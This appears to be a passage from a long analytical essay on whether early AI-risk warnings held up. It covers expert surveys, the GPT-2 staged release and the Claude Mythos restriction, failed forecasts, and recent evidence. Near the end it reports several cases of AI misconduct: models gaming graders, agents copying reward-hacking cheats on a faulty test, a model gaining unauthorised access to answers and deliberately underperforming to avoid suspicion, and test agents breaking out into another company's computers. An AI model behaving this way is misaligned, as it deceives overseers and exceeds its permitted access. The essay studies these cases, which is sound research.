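These forecasts are compatible with Etzioni's results, even though no fellow chose "the next 10 years". Etzioni asked for a single answer, so someone who saw a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within 15 years and an even chance within 40 would still choose "more than 25 years". His poll could not record a less-than-even chance of early arrival, though such a chance matters a great deal in deciding on precautions.

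For the questions on danger, respondents read an excerpt in which Russell argues that a capable machine's goal may not match human values and adds the argument from instrumental convergence. The survey also included a version of the intelligence explosion argument. The table gives the full distribution of answers, which does not always total 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
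|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Important: 34% | Among the most important: 5% |
| Value of working on it today, compared with other AI problems | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | The same: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| Difficulty, compared with other AI problems | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | The same: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |
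| Priority society should give AI safety research, compared with now | Much less: 5% | Less: 6% | The same: 41% | More: 35% | Much more: 12% |
| Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 0–20%: 26% | 21–40%: 24% | 41–60%: 21% | 61–80%: 17% | 81–100%: 12% |

The median probabilities respondents gave for the long-run effect of such machines on humanity were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for neutral, 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last. (Medians need not add up to 100.) Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, later objected that asking about extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He was criticizing a later survey in the series, but the objection applies to some extent here.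 A respondent who thinks an outcome is nearly impossible may still enter a small round number when a form asks for one.

Writing for AI Impacts, Katja Grace saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. This is a generous description of support for the conclusions. Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell's problem at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought work on it today less valuable than work on other problems in AI, which is close to Ng's position. Yet 47 percent also wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and only 11 percent wanted a lower one. These views are consistent if very few people were working on safety in 2016. A researcher could then want a few more people to work on it while believing that most colleagues' time was better spent on other problems.

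### When would work have to start?

The objection that it was too early is about prematurity in the everyday sense. Testing it takes two numbers, and the public argument was nearly always about only one of them. Let D be the number of years until the danger arrives, and S the number of years it takes to find a solution and put it into use. To be ready in time, people must start no later than

D − S

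years from now. A danger 60 years away leaves 40 years to spare if the solution takes 20, and none if it takes 60.

Two advocates of early work made this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

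Suppose the work takes 20 years, and apply that to Etzioni's poll, counting from 2016.

| Work starts | Solution ready | Fellows whose superintelligence could arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2036 | Some of the 7.5% |
| 2021 | 2041 | All of the 7.5% |
| 2041 | 2061 | All of the 7.5% and an unknown part of the 67.5% |

If the six fellows who expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years were right, work had to start within five years and might already have been late. If the 54 who expected it later were right, work could wait at least five years, but the poll gave no upper limit, so the right starting date might have been 2022 or 2400. If the 20 who answered "never" were right, no work was needed.

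If the shares are treated as probabilities and the 7.5 percent is spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2026 to 2041, each year accounts for half a percentage point. Starting in 2016 instead of 2021 would bring the solution forward by five years, and so raise the probability of being ready in time by roughly 2.5 percentage points. If the loss is on the scale Bostrom described, superintelligence really is dangerous without the solution, and the research would succeed, that gain would easily justify paying some researchers, but not diverting the whole field.

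The argument assumes that a solution would take 20 years. If it took five, work could have started as late as 2021 and still finished by the earliest date any fellow chose. If it took 40, work had to start in 2016 to finish by 2056. Neither survey included a question about how long a solution would take. The closest evidence is Grace and colleagues' question on difficulty, where a third of respondents thought Russell's problem harder than others in AI and about a quarter thought it easier.

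Etzioni could have replied that 20 years of work can wait until superintelligence is 25 years away. That would be a sensible policy if anyone could tell when that point had arrived. Brooks's evidence suggests that nobody can, and the errors in the 2016 forecasts support him. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition within about 34 years, and of routinely proving publishable theorems within about 43. AI systems were doing mathematics at both levels by 2026. The same respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which describes a talk on the third report from Horvitz's project, raises the question of why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

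### Could early work have been useful?

The best reply to the timing argument is that starting early doesn't help if the early work is useless. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compared designing specific safety mechanisms for advanced AI to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". He didn't object to raising awareness and exploring possibilities, but thought safety had to be worked out for a particular kind of machine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI safety researchers have published a great deal, but the amount published doesn't show that the work is useful.

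The same calculation can include Littman's point. Suppose the machine's design becomes clear in 2021, and only a tenth of what researchers learn before then is useful afterwards. Five years of early work would then save half a year of later work, and starting in 2016 would add 0.25 percentage points to the chance of being ready in time, rather than the 2.5 estimated earlier. The climate comparison does not help here, because climate scientists already knew which gases to cut.

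The research of that period has had mixed results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, concentrated on idealised agents, including the theory of self-rewriting machines that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had recommended in 2010. Companies that build language models make little direct use of this work. They train large networks on examples and human feedback, without writing down a complete utility function. Littman's warning applies fairly well to the institute's research.

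Other researchers started from learning systems that already existed. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The problems included reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising a system when people cannot check all its work, both of which later appeared in much more capable systems. In 2017 two members of the group and several colleagues described a way to train a system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The method made chatbots better at doing what users wanted, which also made them better products and probably sped up the whole field. Its overall effect on the danger is therefore hard to judge.

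The more useful research was mostly work that people could test on existing machines. A funder in 2016 might have guessed this, but that guess depended on neural networks continuing to improve. Neural networks had disappointed researchers before, and if progress had stalled again, the practical work might have been wasted instead.

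## GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf, 2019 onwards

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing English prose, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have often cited the episode as a case of crying wolf. OpenAI was worried about misuse by spammers and propagandists, and did not suggest that the program might escape human control. The episode is therefore a better test of the warners' judgement than of their central argument, that advanced AI might escape human control. Some of their early forecasts test that argument more directly.

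### The announcement and the headlines

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue any opening a user typed, one word at a time. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on popular subjects, but that it could do badly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

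OpenAI therefore released a much smaller model and withheld the full model's parameters, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss when to publish and when to hold back, as biologists and computer security researchers already did.

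The next day the *Independent* ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). The announcement had not called GPT-2 dangerous. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they did not know the model was dangerous but were not completely sure it wasn't, and were more concerned about text generators in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous to release" line an "overwrought headline".

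But OpenAI had helped produce such headlines. It briefed selected journalists in advance with an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so they could easily assume the general worries were about GPT-2. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

### Nine months of releases

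In May OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
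| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Outside partners tested the larger versions before their release. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University finding that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. But by November Cornell had given the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two as a reason to release the full model.

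Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for ideologies including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI had seen only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, and no actual cases, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but most of its flags could still be wrong if few articles were machine-written. If one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right about 95 percent of articles of both kinds, then out of 10,000 articles it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. About five flags in six will be wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be wrong. OpenAI had suggested in August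 that a working detector would probably need to be at least that accurate.

### Arguments for publishing at once

The most practical objection was that anyone with moderate funds could build the same thing. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government that wanted to flood another country with propaganda could easily afford this. In August a group at Brown University built a copy of the full model and described it in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues). Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models are the best tools for detecting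 their own output.

Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) argues more generally that technologies that deceive lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Photoshop, for example, did little harm because everybody learned that photographs can be faked. Zhang accepted secrecy for technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to misuse directly. In OpenAI's showpiece story, the unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

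Zhang's argument works better for faked photographs of presidents than for spam, which is profitable even if only one recipient in many thousands is careless. If he was right, the frightening headlines were also somewhat useful, because the public learned from them what text generators could do. His practical disagreement with OpenAI was small, since he would have accepted a short delay if the company had committed to a release date.

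The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything like a rigorous risk assessment, so independent researchers had little to check.

### Was the alarm mistaken?

Whether the precaution was worthwhile depends largely on how much of the risk it removed. It removed almost none of the risk from a government with $50,000 and somewhat more of the risk from an amateur spammer. The potential harm was more spam and propaganda, which is serious but far from catastrophic. The precaution probably gave little protection, but it also caused little direct disruption, because most researchers could work with the smaller versions while they waited.

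Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release of GPT-2 had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for its text generator Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI also ended its precaution, which makes this warning easier to judge than one people still heed. In November 2019 it released the full model for anyone to download, and no known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. The model's weakness therefore explains the lack of harm better than OpenAI's caution does. But the danger was real, and by 2024 groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used OpenAI's later models in covert influence campaigns, although OpenAI found that none had gained much of an audience.

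The warning about GPT-2 is therefore best described as a correct fear about too weak a model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has come to a similar view. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that well-founded forecasts about AI come true eventually, but that forecasters have "a poor record" on when, at what scale and how severely. Clark considers this a big problem when people use such forecasts to justify present policy. Willison also notes that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20.

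Staged release continued after the dispute, with some difficulties. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried it with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model's parameters leaked after 12 days. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering.

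### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, whose founders include Clark and two of his co-authors on the GPT-2 announcement, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, through a programme called Project Glasswing that offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

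The comparison with GPT-2 came within a day. On 8 April a user of the forum Hacker News, surprisetalk (2026), reposted an old *Slate* article headlined "OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release", and a commenter complained that AI companies had been overhyping their models for years. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a reaction that the report "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

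Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, as separate skills. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

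The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In the code library curl, which several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, especially on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn points out that the institute could not establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

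Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism about Mythos, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Epoch AI was firmer, concluding that the capabilities were more than hype and that wide access would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

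This makes GPT-2 a poor guide to Mythos. Attackers can't exploit a flaw once it has been repaired, so a head start of a few months permanently removes some of the risk, whereas OpenAI's delay could not make readers less gullible. If the trend in Epoch AI's index is reliable, Anthropic's head start was also several months long, and nobody could have closed the gap by spending $50,000.

### Forecasts that failed

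The most obvious errors in the older warnings are their dates. Both of I. J. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine have passed, though Vernor Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not. Good's missed dates, like those of the optimists, are evidence against claims that the danger is close, but not against the claim that such a machine would be hard to control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early record is worse. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, collected examples of his failed predictions because he thought people were deferring too readily to Yudkowsky, who by then considered it virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules, to cause human extinction in the near future. In 2001, he and his colleagues guessed that their own AI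 would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Yudkowsky disowns on his website everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and it would be harsh to hold him to everything he believed at twenty. Garfinkel labelled the examples "cherry-picked" and said that he was mostly not engaging with the substance of the arguments. The examples are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's probabilities, especially the extreme ones, but they don't identify a faulty step in his reasoning.

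Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would develop matters more. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether one project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team has some deep insights, goes away to write a program that can improve itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Hanson expected many organisations to make gradual progress and build on each other's work. So far Hanson has been closer. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and later models needed enormous data centres. Several companies have stayed within months of one another.

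Garfinkel discussed the implications in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. If machines go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, their makers cannot learn from weaker versions, and the first serious mistake may be impossible to correct. If progress is smoother, people should see weaker machines misbehave and have a chance to correct them. The error therefore weakens two important claims: that people must solve the whole problem in advance, and that the first superintelligence would face no rivals. It does not affect the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, since that argument does not depend on how many people built the machine. Nick Bostrom's objection to testing also partly holds, because smooth progress helps only if weaker machines misbehave where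 people can see it.

In 1999 Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology itself and hoped that superintelligence would arrive first and protect people from it. In his 2008 chapter, nanotechnology was a weapon that a superintelligence might build by designing proteins, emailing the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and persuading somebody to mix the results into the first tiny machines. The argument requires only one workable route from a computer to power in the world, so it doesn't depend on this scenario, which a reader could reasonably find far-fetched. Breaking into other computers is a much less exotic route. Without nanotechnology, the danger would remain, but it would be less certain and develop more slowly.

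### Did the warners cry wolf?

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose told a panel of technologists that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". Companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone predicted that those systems would end the world. When one advocate of AI safety asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of catastrophe that had failed, nobody produced a clear example. This is weak evidence because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably sympathised. The replies did include some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a possible threat to human existence if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already published a model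 above the lower limit. A proposed rule is not a forecast, but someone who sees the rule and then the harmless model could understandably confuse the two.

How much credibility a false alarm should cost depends on what people are judging. Suppose a reader in 2019 thought OpenAI equally likely to be careful or to be chasing publicity. Suppose also that a careful laboratory would raise an alarm over a harmless model one time in five, and a publicity-seeking one four times in five. Once GPT-2 had proved harmless, the probability that OpenAI was careful would fall from one half to

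(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The same event should hardly change the reader's view of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. GPT-2 was nowhere near superintelligent, so people who believed in that danger had as much reason as anyone else to expect GPT-2 to be harmless. Only readers who had accepted the danger largely on OpenAI's word should now believe in it less.

One person's errors also should not count equally against everyone who gave warnings. Yudkowsky's mistaken predictions about dates, for example, are poor evidence about Stuart Russell's judgement. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews regrets dismissing a group of people who took AI seriously in 2015, and notes that they disagreed with one another about its dangers then and still do.

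A weakness of this reply is that the warners' clean record means little if they have made no forecast that events could have refuted, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates for the arrival of dangerous AI. But the advocate who asked for examples on Twitter wrote that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared by about the start of 2035, it would be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

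## The change of mind among leading researchers since 2023

By the time Roose made that complaint, two of the scientists who had done most to make modern AI possible were also warning about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had worked on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had little interest in them. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who then worked at Facebook. Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, changed their minds about the danger in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

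### Hinton's comparison with the brain

Hinton left Google in early May 2023. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gave his age, 75, as one reason, but he also wanted to warn people. He had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, he said in a quote published by Fortune (2023). He had worried before about autonomous weapons and propaganda but had "kind of ignored the existential threat", he said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*.

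Hinton was shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he began to suspect the reverse. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) starts from a difference in hardware. A digital computer uses a lot of energy, but exactly the same model can run on many physically different machines, so the model survives if any one machine is lost. A thousand copies can each study something different and pool what they learn by exchanging the numbers that training has changed, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

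Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, put the rate of human speech at 39 bits a second. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 16 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-centre link carrying 400 billion bits a second could send them in 40 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because a teacher can explain quantum mechanics without transmitting every connection in her brain. But it suggests why machines that learned only as well as people could soon know far more than any person.

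Knowledge alone would not make a machine dangerous, but Hinton expected that somebody would sooner or later let machines set their own subgoals. He thought the machines would quickly find that having more control helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro had presented this argument, known as instrumental convergence, at a conference fifteen years earlier. The change was in Hinton's estimate of how capable the machines would be, and how soon.

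### Why Bengio had set the arguments aside

In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that an AI's behaviour might depart from what people intend, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and thought loss of control might become relevant only in a distant future.

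His reasons were much the same as Andrew Ng's and Michael Littman's. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected a human-level machine to work quite differently from existing ones, so it was hard to design safety mechanisms in advance.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures. He had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients for deliberate reasoning, but GPT-4 then made visible progress in it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He now estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. TIME reports that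 he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

This undermined two of his reasons. If human-level machines would resemble existing ones, safety researchers could experiment on the existing ones. And if a solution would take 20 years to develop, work had to begin immediately, even if human-level machines arrived at the latest date in his range. Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

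He also gives a less flattering explanation. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he thinks people in that position tend to reach for reassuring arguments. He put this more strongly in an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, where he admits to "motivated reasoning" and to minimising his colleagues' arguments, and says he told himself that other people would find the fixes in time.

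In the letter, unlike the essay, Bengio was urging staff at AI companies to resign, and confessing to a fault he suspects in them helps his case. His motives also do not show that his reasons were bad. In 2019 someone with no stake in AI research could have looked at the same systems and thought human-level AI was decades away. The belief that others would find the fixes is harder to defend, because very few people were looking for any.

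### Two statements and a survey

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio signed it, and Brown reports that more than 27,000 other people had done so by early May. The companies did not pause. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, according to the newsletter Obsolete, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies. The signatories gave no probability, and neither had the AAAI panel of 2009, which had wanted to reassure the public.

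That autumn Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a larger version of their 2016 survey, after running another in the summer of 2022. They report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15 percent of those invited.

| | 2016 | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
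| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 47% | 69% | 70% |

The expected date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer in little more than one. The median probability of disaster did not change. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The samples differ somewhat because the 2023 survey covered more venues, and Thomas Dietterich's complaint that asking about extinction promotes the idea applies to that survey. Even so, most researchers fairly clearly took the progress as evidence about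 timing rather than about the level of risk.

### Have machines reached expert ability?

The early warnings contained several separate claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others. The least controversial today is that machines would reach the level of human experts. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version that a computer could check was ready the next day. In November, AI was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous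 open problem in mathematics.

Some neural networks now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a sceptic can no longer reasonably say, as one could in 2016, that such systems recognise patterns but cannot reason. It is less certain whether this ability extends far beyond mathematics. Mathematics suits machine learning unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, which lets developers have a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the correct answers automatically. They have no such check for a foreign policy or a hiring decision.

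In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes wisdom and social skills, and the proofs give hardly any information about either.

### Are machines speeding up AI research?

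Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to design better machines in ever shorter rounds, without the gains shrinking too fast. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

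People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose the other 12 percent took no time at all and the 88 percent took as long as they always had. Programming would then go

1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14

times as fast as before. The real figure is probably higher, since AI also helps with the changes that people steer. On the other hand, programming is only part of research, and researchers must still wait for experiments to run.

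A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict this. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing work too recent for the October report. Both statements could also be true. If each advance in AI is harder than the last, a laboratory without AI assistance would slow down, and help from AI might be just enough to keep it on trend. AI would then account for much of the progress without making it faster than before.

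The index would have to curve upwards to indicate a runaway process. An internal index is better evidence than an interview remark by an executive with products to sell. So I. J. Good was right that machines would help design machines, but Google DeepMind's figures do not show the explosion he expected to follow.

### Do trained systems pursue what their makers intended?

Wiener's worry about badly stated goals has gained the most direct experimental support. Bengio, who chairs an international report on AI safety, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The changes included early signs of deception and cheating.

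Many current systems learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This could produce a model that aims to do what its developers intended, or one that aims to score well. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

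Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The grader's influence is

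(broken promises if the model believes the grader rewards completion) − (broken promises if it believes the grader rewards honesty).

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
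| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

It is unlikely that the later model had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. To check this, the team also used trivial coding-style preferences, such as double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence over the model rose during training, although the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and did not mention the grader.

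These were unfinished versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the results. It might also have taught the model only what graders look for, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which tracks its grader would do well on safety tests too. Bostrom argued in 2014 that good behaviour under testing is weak evidence about a clever machine, and tracking the grader can produce such behaviour without any long-term plot. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious".

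Cheating can also spread between systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are AI models that work with little human direction. Vaid gave them programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could first read a shared record of their teammates' work, marked "accepted" or "rejected".

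| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A single sentence could greatly increase cheating, even when agents had no example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Many agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, despite the written rule. Vaid notes another possibility, that the record simply showed them a method that worked, which would explain why some copied even rejected cheats.

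He also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 percent of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, but 12 percent were if the honest ones posted warnings about the faulty test.

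The behaviour is not inevitable, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments and used only programming tasks. He also cites another team that found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of companies may depend on the test.

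Together, these experiments provide evidence that was missing in Wiener's day, tying an isolated claim to accepted knowledge. An engineer no longer needs a story about a bottle factory to see that a system can pass its test while violating its instructions. The experiments give much less support to instrumental convergence, because no agent in either study tried to stay switched on or gather resources to serve a later goal.

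### Has anyone lost control?

No AI system has caused a catastrophic loss of control, but a limited loss of control occurred in July 2026. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that agents OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into another company's computers.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the people who gave warnings, as GPT-2's harmlessness was, because most of them expected a catastrophe only from far more capable machines. But they cannot count the smaller failures as proof either. A catastrophe would require a system that could keep going while well-resourced people tried hard to stop it, and nobody has seen a system do that.

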